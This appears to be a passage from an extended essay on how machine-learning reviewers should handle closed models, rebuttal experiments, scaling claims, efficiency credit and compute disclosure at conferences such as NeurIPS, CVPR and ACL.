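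*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uses for which a closed model is good enough from uses for which it is not. One successful run is enough to show that some system can do a task, or to produce a solution that people can verify, such as a mathematical proof. Comparing models is harder because the provider can change the model without notice. On a test of recognizing prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions. The provider may also add hidden instructions, filters or tools, so the score measures the whole product, not the language model alone.

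Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models as an upper baseline, "however unstable," which is close to Rogers's concession. They also want reviewers to be able to reject papers that draw conclusions from closed models without addressing these problems, but Dong and colleagues do not want missing details about a model to become grounds for rejection. The two positions are compatible, because authors can quickly add a missing version number but may have no support for a conclusion about why a closed model wins. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no conference policy on studying closed models other than ARR's.

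### New experiments during the rebuttal

Even a necessary experiment may take longer than the rebuttal period. CVPR tells reviewers not to demand substantial new experiments in the rebuttal but permits "small, reasonable checks."

The organizers of the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) were stricter in 2025 and told reviewers not to request additional results at all (*Instruction for Reviews*). Authors could ignore such requests, and area chairs were not to hold this against them (*Instruction for Rebuttal*). The one-page reply was for correcting errors and clarifying the paper.

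These rules limit when reviewers may ask for an experiment, but a paper still needs enough evidence for its claims. If a paper's main claim depends on a run that would take a month, the reviewer has to judge the paper without it and can still recommend rejection. CoRL's rule protects authors with few GPUs, but it also discourages authors from reporting a two-hour check that would have settled a reviewer's doubt.

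CVPR's rule restricts the experiments reviewers can demand but not those authors can volunteer, so a group that can run many experiments in a week keeps an advantage. In one of CVPR's sample justifications, the reviewer gives the authors credit for adding results on a third dataset. In another, the reviewer faults them for claiming to have fixed a problem without providing the new results.

### Do small-scale findings hold for larger models?

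Reviewers often have a good reason to ask for a larger experiment. ARR's list of common problems in papers includes claims that go beyond the tested sample, and one of its examples, about large language models (LLMs), is "LLMs of a certain size != LLMs." Whether the objection matters depends on how often results from small models fail to hold in larger ones.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared setting. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and most of those that did were minor or came from the codebase the researchers used. The main tests used a model of about 220 million parameters, so the failures are better evidence about differences in code and training recipes than about scale. The study therefore gives a reviewer a better case for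 requesting a test in a second codebase than for requesting a larger model.

An update, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), repeated the exercise with newer modifications and got the same overall result at 1.2 billion parameters. Its recommendations include several runs with different random starting values and a check that a gain is stable across model sizes.

Some gains shrink as models grow. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), smaller random starting values reduced the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in a model with 1.5 billion. The researchers traced the decline to two other parts of the design, one of which hid the difference in starting values. When they removed both obstacles, the gain returned. A reviewer who had seen the result for only one model would have expected too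 much from the original method if that model was the small one, or dismissed a sound idea if it was the large one.

Other gains grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the compute multiplier as a function of the compute budget. They compared transformers with the older LSTM design, using models of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target for the loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A test limited to the easy target would have understated the transformer's advantage.

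For most of the other changes they tested, including several improvements to the transformer since 2017 and the choice of optimizer, the multiplier barely changed with scale. This supports authors who test modest changes on small models. But the largest of these models had 29 million parameters, and the gain from small starting values faded between 100 million and 1.5 billion, so a gain that is stable across very small models may still fade in larger ones.

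The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a combined improvement of about 22 times over the LSTM, but the measured improvement was about 8 times. A method that helps an old recipe may therefore add little to a modern one, and a reviewer can ask for a test on a modern recipe without asking for a larger model.

Lourie and colleagues found that well-tuned small models could predict the loss of models about ten times larger. Beyond that, predictions from independent samples of runs diverged widely because they depended on the floor that the loss approaches, about which small models give little information. Their approach also requires the training data to stay the same, so it does not cover papers that propose better training data. Rankings of methods applied after the main training may also change with model size.

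Researchers also disagree about whether the loss is a sufficient measure. According to Lourie and colleagues, models that predict text equally well have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data, and this held for the two transformer designs they compared. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* treats the loss as an unreliable guide to performance on actual tasks. A reviewer can ask for task results without settling this, because authors already have the trained models and testing them on a few tasks takes little compute compared with training them.

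These studies give reviewers more reason to ask for results at several sizes than for one very large run. Suppose a method has a compute multiplier of 1.5 at 100 million parameters and 1.2 at 400 million. If the multiplier falls by the same proportion with each fourfold increase in size, it will be 0.96 at 1.6 billion, and the advantage will be gone. If training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so the two smaller runs together take about 7 percent of the compute of one run at 1.6 billion. The trend is only a forecast, but a reviewer who saw only the result at 100 million parameters would have no evidence that the advantage shrinks with size.

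### Three invented cases

Suppose a paper reports that removing every eighth layer from a particular model with one billion parameters leaves its accuracy on three benchmarks unchanged, and a reviewer asks for the same experiment on a model with 70 billion parameters. The result might be interesting, but the paper's claim concerns only the smaller model, so the reviewer should drop the request or list it as a suggestion.

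The reviewer can still ask why the authors chose this model, since ARR expects them to connect that choice to their claim. The authors can answer in a sentence, without using any compute. The reviewer could also reasonably ask how large a drop in accuracy the benchmarks could have detected, because "unchanged" means little if the test is too small to reveal a two-point loss. But if the title were "Language Models Do Not Need All Their Layers," the paper would be making a much broader claim, and the reviewer would be right to object.

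Another paper compares a new training method with a baseline at one billion parameters, training each for 576 GPU-hours, and concludes that the method works "for language models." A reviewer asks for the same comparison at 7 billion. The reviewer is right to object, because the paper tested one model size and its claim covers all of them. But the larger experiment is a poor remedy, as the table shows. The table's figures are based on training data growing in step with model size and the authors having eight GPUs.

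| Remedy | New compute | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods at 7 billion parameters, without new tuning | 56,448 GPU-hours | 294 days |
| Both methods at 250 and 500 million parameters, without new tuning | 360 GPU-hours | about 2 days |
| The same two sizes, with 30 short trials per method and size | 1,440 GPU-hours | 7.5 days |
| Limiting the claim to one billion parameters | None | None |

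The reviewer should offer the authors a choice between the last two rows. The untuned runs in the second row use less compute, but small models are more sensitive to their settings, so a poorly tuned baseline could create a false trend. If the gain is steady across the three sizes, the authors can reasonably claim that it should hold for somewhat larger models. If the gain shrinks, they have to say so or find the cause. The tuned runs take slightly longer than CVPR's reply window, so in the rebuttal the authors can only narrow the claim.

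Reviewers should apply this standard consistently. In the papers Dong and colleagues examined, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44 percent of mentions of open models of known size. A reviewer who rejected every general claim based on models of that size would reject much of the field. Asking the authors to name the sizes they tested solves most of the problem.

**A claim to beat all existing systems.** A third paper proposes a question-answering system, compares it with five open models and claims that it outperforms "all existing systems." Closed commercial models are existing systems, so a comparison with them bears directly on the claim, and H14 allows the reviewer to ask for it. Testing one closed model would cost only about $50, assuming 1,000 questions, 5,000 tokens per answer and a price of $10 per million tokens.

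The reviewer should ask for the exact version of the closed model, the date of the test and the saved answers, so that readers can examine the comparison after the provider retires the model. Authors who do not want to run the test can claim only the best score among the open models they tried. Authors who run it and lose to the closed model must also narrow their claim, but once they do, the loss alone is no reason to reject the paper under ARR's rules.

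A win over the closed model would support the claim about scores even if that model had seen the test questions, because seeing them would only have raised its score. The win would not show that the new method is better than the company's method, since nobody outside the company knows how the two systems differ. If the reviewer also asks the authors to retrain their system at the presumed size of the commercial one, the reviewer should drop that request, because the paper claims only to beat existing systems.

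## Should efficiency count in a paper's favour?

Reviewers who ask for a larger experiment assume that more compute would make a paper better. In 2019, two groups of researchers argued that the field should also value methods that need less compute.

### The 2019 proposals

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the energy that language-processing models take to train. They ran each model for up to a day, measured how much power the processors drew, and scaled the result up to the full training time. Their formula is

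energy in kWh = 1.58 × t × (p_c + p_r + g × p_g) / 1,000

where t is the training time in hours, p_c and p_r are the watts that the CPUs and the memory draw, g is the number of GPUs and p_g is the watts per GPU. The factor 1.58 was the average overhead of data centers in 2018, mainly for cooling. They then assumed 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the US average. Counting only the eight GPUs, the 576 GPU-hour run in the running example comes to about 637 kWh and 608 pounds (276 kg).

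The final training run often accounts for a small part of the compute a project uses. Strubell and colleagues analysed the logs of one of their own projects, which had won a best-paper award. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, but over 172 days they had run 4,789 training jobs totalling 239,942 GPU-hours. Renting that much compute would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000, compared with $52 to $175 for training the model once.

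The most striking example in "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" (2019) was another group's automated search for a better translation model. The search raised the score on English-to-German translation by 0.1 points and cost at least $150,000. The paper estimated that the search, if run on GPUs, would have emitted about five times as much carbon dioxide as a car does in its lifetime. It recommended that authors report training time and sensitivity to settings, and that researchers prioritise efficient algorithms and hardware.

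Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, wanted efficiency to become a criterion for judging papers, alongside accuracy. They used the name "Red AI" for research that buys better scores with massive compute, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without increasing compute. They summarized the cost of a result R as

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of experiments needed to find good settings. Doubling all three multiplies the cost by eight. In the running example, E × D corresponds to the 576 GPU-hour run. The search took three times as much, so H is 4 and the total is 2,304 GPU-hours. A method that worked without any tuning would therefore cut the total by three quarters, even if its training run were no cheaper. The formula is a simplification, as Schwartz and colleagues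 acknowledge, because it leaves out the number of passes over the data and some settings make each example more expensive.

"Green AI" shows how little attention efficiency received by classifying a sample of 60 conference papers by their main claimed contribution. In the sample, 90 percent of the ACL papers, 80 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 75 percent of the CVPR papers aimed at accuracy. Only 10 percent of the ACL papers and 20 percent of the CVPR papers claimed a gain in efficiency. The sample is small, so these percentages are rough.

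Schwartz and colleagues asked conferences to advise reviewers to value papers that have benefits such as efficiency, even if they don't improve on the state of the art. They called Green AI an "option" and did not want to ban expensive research, which they said had made valuable contributions.

### What conferences did

The ACL took up the idea first. Its executive committee appointed a working group that included Strubell and three of the four people who wrote *Green AI*. In *Efficient NLP policy document* (Arase, Blunsom and colleagues, 2021), the group asked members to comment on its proposals for reducing the field's compute costs. The ACL posted a policy the following April (ACL, 2022) and still lists it among its policies.

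*Efficient and Equitable Natural Language Processing in the Age of Deep Learning*, a report by Dodge, Gurevych and colleagues on a seminar in June 2022, lists the policy's three recommendations. Conferences should add a question to the review form and instructions for reviewers and authors, hold a permanent track for papers on efficiency, and award badges to encourage authors to submit code and data. But each conference's program chairs, who change every year, can ignore the policy. One participant expected changes made through ARR to last longer, because the executive committee controls ARR.

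In the 2021 survey by Lee and colleagues, 89.8 percent of respondents said they would consider submitting to an efficiency track. EMNLP created one in 2022. ARR and NeurIPS now tell reviewers that an efficiency gain can be a contribution, and CVPR has introduced efficiency awards.

In *Carbon Footprint Reporting Should Be Routine in ML Research*, a position paper at ICML 2026, Chiu examined 1,000 papers from ICML 2025 and found that 57.3 percent gave some information about compute, up from 17 percent in a sample of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019. Only 9.0 percent of the ICML papers reported energy use, and 5.9 percent reported carbon emissions. Chiu asks reviewers to flag any efficiency claim made without energy data.

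*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2025), also a position paper at the same conference, proposes that researchers adjust performance scores for the resources used and register large experiments in advance. It also proposes a cap on the AI industry's carbon emissions, which no conference could impose.

### Measures that disagree

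Reviewers need a way to measure efficiency before they can credit it. Schwartz and colleagues recommended counting arithmetic operations, because the count is the same on any machine. They rejected running time and electricity use because both depend on the hardware, carbon emissions because they depend on the local power supply, and parameter count because models of the same size can require different amounts of computation.

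However, an operation count is a poor guide to speed. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared several measures and found that they often rank models differently. The table shows four versions of ViT-Base, an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and processes each patch as a unit.

| Patch width | Parameters | Operations per image | Time per image |
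|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 86.5 million | 78.5 billion | 7.17 ms |
| 16 pixels | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 1.30 ms |
| 32 pixels | 88.2 million | 4.4 billion | 0.39 ms |
| 64 pixels | 95.3 million | 0.9 billion | 0.11 ms |

The version with the most parameters is 65 times as fast as the one with the fewest. Larger patches need more parameters in the first layer but give the rest of the model far fewer patches to process.

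In this table, operation counts and time agree, but they can diverge when the designs differ. EfficientNet, a family of image models, gives the best accuracy for a given number of operations or parameters, whereas Swin Transformers give the best accuracy for a given speed. EfficientNet does well on operation count because its designers used an automated search that optimized for it. Speed also depends on how many operations a chip can carry out at once, so a wide model with few layers can be faster than a deep one with the same operation count. *The Framework Tax* (2023) similarly warns that operation and parameter counts often fail to predict efficiency in practice.

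Processor time can vary greatly with the chip. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the translation search would have taken 32,623 hours on one of Google's TPU chips, or 274,120 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Their cost estimates for the search ran from $44,000 to $3.2 million, depending on the chip and the rental price.

Carbon emissions from the same experiment on the same hardware depend on where it runs. By Chiu's figures, 1,000 GPU-hours emit 6 kg of carbon dioxide in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia. If reviewers scored papers on carbon, a group could improve its score by moving its computation to Quebec, and groups in places with coal power would lose points for their location. Chiu also suggests converting energy to carbon at one reference rate for everyone. That removes the unfairness, but the result is the energy figure multiplied by a constant, so it adds no information about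 the method.

Another choice is which parts of a model's life to count. Inference, the use of a finished model, made up 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning computation, according to 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that Dehghani and colleagues cite. A method that reduces the compute needed for training but increases it for each prediction could therefore use more compute overall if many people use the model. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring the resources used by one training run or one prediction is no longer enough, and call for life-cycle assessment, which covers a system's development and deployment. That is a sensible standard for a company's product, but researchers submitting a conference paper seldom know how many people will use their method.

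Claims about efficient training also depend on how the baseline was tuned. Suppose a paper reports that a new method comes within half a point of the baseline after a quarter of the training time. The baseline's developers tuned it for its final score. If they had tuned it for a short run, for example by lowering the learning rate earlier, it might have matched the new method in that time. Dehghani and colleagues consider such a claim invalid unless the authors have tuned the baseline for efficient training too. Skipping that tuning is the same fault as leaving the baseline untuned in a claim about accuracy.

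"The Efficiency Misnomer" advises authors to report every available measure of efficiency and to limit their claims to the setting they tested. A reviewer can apply this by asking which resource the authors claim to save. If they say that a model runs faster on phones, they need timings from a phone. If they say that it takes fewer resources to train, they need GPU-hours on a named chip or, better, energy use.

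### One number or a curve

Even with an agreed measure of resource use, a reviewer has to combine it with accuracy. Dividing one by the other is the simplest way, but the result is misleading. Suppose one method gains 0.1 points for 1 extra GPU-hour, and another gains 5 points for 100. The first looks twice as efficient, because it needs 10 GPU-hours per point and the second needs 20. Yet 0.1 points may be less than the difference between two runs of the same model, and nobody can get 5 points by applying the first method fifty times. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' idea of adjusting performance for resource use has this problem if the adjustment is a simple division.

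The alternative is to plot score against cost and mark the Pareto frontier, as the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* does. A method is on this accuracy–cost frontier if no other method is at least as good on both score and cost and strictly better on one. The table adds invented methods to the running example. Method F is a new proposal, and the last two columns show the frontier before and after F is published.

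| Method | GPU-hours | Score | On the frontier before F | On the frontier after F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80.0 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 20 | 83.4 | Not yet published | Yes |
| B | 40 | 82.0 | Yes | No |
| Baseline | 100 | 83.4 | Yes | No |
| D | 150 | 82.8 | No | No |
| New method | 576 | 84.1 | Yes | Yes |

Method F matches the baseline with a fifth of the compute, and it makes both the baseline and method B obsolete for anyone who cares only about score and compute. A reviewer who looked only at the top score would miss this progress, because F sets no record. Ranking the methods by points per GPU-hour would also hide it. Method A has the highest ratio, at 8.0 compared with 4.2 for F, simply because it uses the least compute.

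The frontier does not show whether 0.7 points are worth the extra compute. The most accurate method is always on it, however much compute it uses, so the new method would still be there at 5,760 GPU-hours. The frontier also changes with the measure of efficiency, as EfficientNet and Swin show, and small steps along it may be due to chance. Each row shows a method at only one compute budget, and F might fall behind the baseline in a compute-matched comparison at 100 GPU-hours.

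Authors can also choose weak competitors for the plot. At the 2022 seminar, the translation researcher Kenneth Heafield said that papers on faster approximations usually compare a new method only with others of the same type, such as one way of pruning (removing parts of a model) with another. But engineers can combine pruning with other shortcuts, so the useful test is whether adding the new method to the best existing combination moves the frontier. Heafield called this a high standard for an average paper. A shared competition in which all teams start from systems that are already efficient partly solves the problem.

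### The environmental case

Schwartz and colleagues gave two reasons for crediting efficiency: the environment and access for researchers with small budgets. The environmental reason has drawn the most objections.

One objection is that research uses too little energy to matter. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, more than half of the respondents were moderately or very concerned about the environmental footprint of language-processing research, but 10.6 percent were not concerned at all. Most of the unconcerned respondents who explained their answer considered the footprint negligible next to air travel, cars or other sciences. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reported that machine learning, for products as well as research, had stayed below 15 percent of Google's energy use for three years. It also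 argued that recent papers had overestimated the footprint of training by factors of 100 to 100,000.

A rough calculation supports the objection. ICML 2026, ICLR 2026, CVPR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025 received about 82,000 submissions in total. If each submission had kept 46 GPUs running day and night for 123 days, the mean GPU count and median project length that Hao and colleagues found, they would have used about 7.8 terawatt-hours at 700 watts per GPU. This is a large overestimate, since the median paper reported four GPUs, but it is still less than 1 percent of the 945 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency projects for the world's data centers in 2030.

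The best reply is that other people adopt published methods. Training Llama 3.1, Meta's largest openly available model of 2024, took 30.84 million GPU-hours, about as much as 53,500 runs of the size in the running example. If a paper's method saved 10 percent of the compute in a run like that, using it once would save more than 3 million GPU-hours. On this argument, a paper's environmental value depends on how others use its method, and the energy used for its own experiments hardly matters.

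But more efficient methods may also raise total energy use, because people use more of what costs less, an increase economists call a rebound effect. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a model with 2.8 million GPU-hours when a comparable Llama model took 30.8 million. DeepSeek's popularity rose by 2,800 percent after the release. They also credit the company with spreading reasoning models, which write about 800 hidden tokens for an 80-token answer. That is eleven times as many tokens as the answer alone, so even with a 90 percent cut in energy per token, each answer would use about 10 percent more energy than before.

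The example does not show how large the rebound was, because some of DeepSeek's new users probably switched from other models, and OpenAI had released a reasoning model before DeepSeek did. The broader trend is easier to document. Google's emissions in 2023 were 48 percent above their 2019 level, mainly because its data centers used more energy, so savings from efficiency have not kept up with growth. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) raises the same concern about open models, since a lower cost per run can lead to more experiments and more modified versions.

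A large rebound in use would mean that reviewers cannot cut emissions by favouring efficient methods. Those methods would be no less valuable as research, because people who use ten times as much of something at a tenth of the price usually benefit from it. The objection therefore weakens only the environmental reason for crediting efficiency.

Some of Lee's respondents said that the ACL was the wrong body to deal with climate change. They preferred regulation, since large technology companies might ignore the ACL's decisions. A participant in the 2022 seminar worried that stricter reviewing could drive large groups out of peer review altogether, and another noted that some already bypass it by publishing preprints and press releases. These are good reasons for conferences not to limit energy use. But conferences are responsible for deciding what counts as a contribution, and a reviewer who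 credits a method for needing a fifth of the compute is judging the method itself. Chiu also describes carbon reporting as a matter of "scientific completeness, not activism."

### Efficient methods and expensive research

Rewarding a method for being efficient is different from marking a paper down for using a lot of compute, and the arguments for the first do not apply to the second. A reviewer who rewards efficiency rates method F more highly because it reaches 83.4 with 20 GPU-hours. A reviewer who penalises compute rates the 84.1 result lower because it took 576 GPU-hours, even if the authors never claimed to save compute. The two create different incentives, though they are not fully separate, since a conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions cannot favour some papers without hurting others' chances.

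Penalising papers for heavy compute use would hurt some of the most useful ones. Schwartz and colleagues cite the tuning study by Melis and colleagues as an example of massive experimentation, but also as a valuable result. Tuned baselines, repeated runs and tests at several model sizes also take compute.

Research that uses a lot of compute can also lead to efficient methods. The version of the Go program AlphaGo that Schwartz and colleagues describe needed 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs for a single game, and its successors were far more efficient. Suppose a search uses 100,000 GPU-hours and finds a design that needs 20 percent less compute to train. The savings match the compute used in the search once the design has replaced 500,000 GPU-hours of training. If nobody adopts the design, the compute is lost, and a reviewer can't know whether others will adopt it.

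At the 2022 seminar, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel argued that clever, efficient methods can often beat large-scale ones at a given moment, and that work on efficiency has in turn often produced methods that scale better. This is a reason to publish both kinds of work, not to penalise large experiments.

Rewarding efficiency also gives authors more reason to report compute honestly than penalising large budgets does. To get credit for efficiency, authors have to state how much compute they used, and reviewers can check whether the baseline got the same treatment. Authors who expect to lose points for a large budget have a reason to leave out failed runs and tuning, which readers most need to know about.

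Compute can be wasted. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares the problem to clinical trials, where researchers calculate in advance how many patients they need so that they don't enroll more. It argues that AI researchers should likewise choose the design that emits the least carbon while still answering the question. Peer review comes too late to enforce this, because researchers have already used the energy by the time a reviewer sees their paper, and a rejection may lead them to run more experiments for the next conference. Registering large experiments in advance, as Bakhtiarifard and colleagues propose, would allow someone to object before the compute is used. The funders and laboratory heads who allocate compute are best placed to do so.

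## Should reviewers see how much compute a paper used?

Reviewers need to know the compute budgets to credit a saving in compute or discount a gain that came from a larger budget. NeurIPS asks authors about compute in a checklist that reviewers can read. In 2026, CVPR collected compute figures from authors but did not show them to reviewers.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Every NeurIPS submission ends with a checklist of sixteen questions, and NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that lacks it. Question 8 of the 2026 version is whether the paper provides, for each experiment, "sufficient information on the computer resources" needed to reproduce it, meaning the type of processor, the memory and the running time.

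The NeurIPS guidance below the question is more demanding. Authors should say whether they used an internal cluster or a cloud provider, give the compute for each run, and estimate the total. They should also disclose whether the full project took more compute than the reported experiments, for instance in preliminary or failed runs, but need not say how much more. In the running example, authors who read "total" as the total for the reported experiments could give 576 GPU-hours, add that preliminary work needed extra compute, and never mention that the search took 1,728. Question 6 asks how the authors chose their hyperparameters, but not how many trials they ran.

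Authors answer "yes," "no" or "n/a" and can add a justification of a sentence or two. A "yes" means only that the authors consider their information sufficient, so its usefulness varies widely. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) answers "yes" and points to an appendix that lists the hardware, the number of GPUs for the main training runs, and separate GPU-hour totals for the reported experiments and the whole project. *TF-PRVR* (2026), a paper on video retrieval, also answers "yes," but its justification mentions only "the GPU/CPU environment."

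NeurIPS calls a "no" on its checklist "perfectly acceptable" if the authors justify it, and one of its examples is a paper that omits error bars because calculating them would have taken too much compute. Reviewers are supposed to treat the checklist as one factor among several, and the NeurIPS handbook says a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. But "inadequate reproducibility" is one of the examples for an overall rating of 2 (reject), so a reviewer who can't tell what it would take to repeat an experiment may still lower the score.

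Reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers can see the answers, and the final answers appear with the published paper. Authors can put the details in supplementary material, which reviewers don't have to read. Reviewers also don't learn who paid for the compute, because authors name their funders and any donors of GPUs or cloud services only in the final version of the paper, after acceptance.

### CVPR's hidden form

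CVPR introduced its Compute Reporting Form as a pilot for the 2026 conference. Every submission had to include one by the supplementary material deadline. The form has five sections, followed by instructions for counting arithmetic operations.

| Section | What authors enter | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Type and number of processors, memory, storage, cloud or local cluster | Yes |
| 2. Task and compute | Scores of the new method and the strongest baseline, and the compute behind the new method | No |
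| 3. Development | Hours for the whole project, divided among training, tuning, ablations, failed runs and other work | No |
| 4. Logs | Anonymized records from Weights & Biases, a service that tracks training runs | No |
| 5. Verification | Confirmation that the information is accurate, and optional comments | Yes |

In the running example, the authors would enter 576 GPU-hours in Section 2. In Section 3 they would enter 2,304 GPU-hours, which includes the search, plus the compute for any ablations and failed runs. Section 3 also has a field for the number of configurations tested. A reviewer who saw both sections would know much more than the NeurIPS question requires authors to disclose.

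However, the two required sections, which CVPR expected to take about five minutes to complete, do not include GPU running time. Hao and colleagues asked the authors they surveyed for both the number of GPUs and the average running time of each, which multiply to give GPU-hours, whereas CVPR required only the number of GPUs.

The required part of the CVPR form reveals little about how much compute a paper used. One 2026 CVPR workshop paper, on detecting objects in images, includes a filled-in copy in its supplement. The authors listed one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory on a shared academic cluster, but left the fields for scores, dataset and hours blank. Without the hours, a reviewer can't tell whether the work took an afternoon or a year on that GPU.

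Section 2 of the form also records the baseline's name and score, but only the new method has fields for training and inference compute. Even someone with the completed form could not tell whether the comparison was compute-matched. The NeurIPS question covers the authors' own experiments, including any baselines they ran, but not baseline scores copied from earlier papers.

Three weeks before the supplementary deadline, CVPR clarified that authors who could not report their compute, or preferred not to, could meet the requirement by submitting the form with an explanation in the comments. The reasons it listed were a lack of time to gather records, proprietary constraints, competitive considerations and institutional policies. CVPR named no penalty for an incomplete form.

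CVPR's original guidelines described a Compute Reporting Committee that worked independently of the review process, but CVPR later clarified that only the program chairs, who finalize the decisions on papers, would see the data. Reviewers and area chairs would not see it, and CVPR promised that the figures would not affect acceptance.

CVPR also promised to delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference, which ended on June 7, 2026. Once the links are deleted in early December, nobody can compare a paper's form with its published text or later citations.

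### Awards and first results

CVPR offered three awards to encourage authors to fill in the optional sections. The "Efficient CVPR" Badge and the "CVPR Compute Gold Star" were for efficient methods and required Sections 1 to 3. The "CVPR Compute Transparency Champion" award was for good logs and required all five sections. Roy Schwartz and Emma Strubell, who led the two 2019 papers on efficiency, were among the committee's chairs, according to AiScholar's *The IEEE/CVF Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition 2026*.

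The form includes a calculation of efficiency:

compute per percentage point = total compute / (100 × |new score − baseline score| / baseline score)

In CVPR's example, a method used 1,000 hours and cut an error measure from 4.85 to 2.01, an improvement of 58.55 percent. That is about 17 hours per percentage point of improvement, and a lower figure is better.

This ratio depends on how authors express their scores. In the running example, accuracy rises from 83.4 to 84.1, a relative improvement of 0.84 percent, so the method used 576 GPU-hours, or 686 per percent of improvement. If the authors reported the same result as an error rate, it would fall from 16.6 to 15.9, an improvement of 4.2 percent, and the ratio would be 137. The method would look five times as efficient with no change to the experiment. Method F from the table of efficient methods, which matched the baseline's 83.4 with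 a fifth of the compute, would have no ratio because its improvement is zero. CVPR compared papers only within similar task categories and allowed its committee to use other criteria, so the committee could have corrected for both problems.

The form's example also puts the compute from Section 2 in the numerator, so the ratio leaves out compute used for tuning. Authors who tried 30 configurations would get the same ratio as authors whose first attempt worked.

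At least two papers won the transparency award. DECaDE (2026), a research center with a base at the University of Surrey, announced that its TokenTrace paper had received it, and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *CVPR Compute Transparency Champion Award* (2026) lists a second group of six recipients. The awards show that some authors were willing to submit complete logs, but not what share of the 16,092 submissions went beyond the required sections.

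CVPR had promised authors that it would publish only aggregated results, and its clarification said the program chairs might report correlations between hardware and reviewers' scores or decisions. One attendee wrote in *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026) that the main result presented in June was a strong correlation between acceptance and a higher GPU count. The attendee thought this was most likely because more GPUs let a group run more experiments and so find something that works. This account is secondhand and gives no figure for the correlation. It still matters for the choice between the two designs, because the correlation arose even though reviewers never saw the forms.

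The CVPR guidelines for 2027 open with a list of new rules and a summary of the grounds for rejection without review, and neither mentions the compute form. CVPR will now reject papers that lack a statement on their use of language models, but it never attached a comparable penalty to the compute form.

### The case for showing reviewers

A benchmark gain is hard to interpret without knowing the budgets behind it, because extra tuning, longer training or more computation per answer can each raise a score. Reviewers are in the best position to obtain missing figures because they can ask during the rebuttal, when the authors still need their approval. A reader who emails the authors after publication has no such influence. CVPR's program chairs could see which forms were blank, but they had promised not to use the forms in judging papers.

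Readers need to know how much compute an experiment used to decide whether they can repeat it. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) tried to collect compute figures for published benchmark results but could not reconstruct them for many papers, even by reading the papers manually. Conferences have asked for this information for some time. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, asked for the computing infrastructure, the average running time or energy use, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. The request for the number of runs went further than question 8 does now.

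Disclosure remains incomplete even so. Chen and colleagues found that only 49.6 percent of the language-processing papers they studied named even one GPU model.

Reproducibility is a reason to publish how much compute a paper used, but a conference could do that after deciding which papers to accept. The only reason to show reviewers any compute information before then is to help them interpret the results.

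Hiding the form also doesn't stop reviewers from estimating a paper's compute, because authors normally state the size of their model and the amount of training data. It mostly withholds the number of configurations the authors tried and the compute the baseline received. Reviewers need this information to judge the comparison and can't work it out themselves.

### The case for hiding the figures

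The first objection to disclosure is that heavy compute use hints at who wrote the paper. Under CVPR's 2026 rules, reviewers should not be able to infer the authors' names "beyond a reasonable doubt." A GPU count rarely makes a reviewer that certain, but it can considerably change their guess.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a paper comes from a certain company. A fifth of that company's papers use more than 1,000 GPUs, compared with one in 200 papers from everyone else. If the paper used more than 1,000 GPUs, the chance that it comes from the company becomes

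0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 68 percent

The numbers are invented, but they show how an unusual budget can identify a group when an ordinary one would not. Tran and colleagues found institutional bias at ICLR, so authors have reason to worry about such guesses. Under the NeurIPS guidance, authors also report whether they used an internal cluster or a cloud provider, which adds another clue, and an unusual type of chip can do the same.

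Another objection is that reviewers might punish both extremes. A reviewer who reads that a model took 100,000 GPU-hours may dismiss the gain as a result of more compute, and one who reads that it took 20 may dismiss the experiments as too small. Both reactions are mistakes if the comparison was fair and the claim matched the evidence. Few reviewers would admit to either, so published reviews can't show how common they are, but an experiment that changed only the reported hardware could.

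If reviewers can't see compute figures, authors have no reason to omit failed runs for fear of a lower score. But CVPR then gave efficiency awards for the lowest compute per point gained, which gave authors another reason to understate their compute. This incentive is probably weaker, because an award matters less than an acceptance, but a conference that wants accurate figures should not give prizes for low ones.

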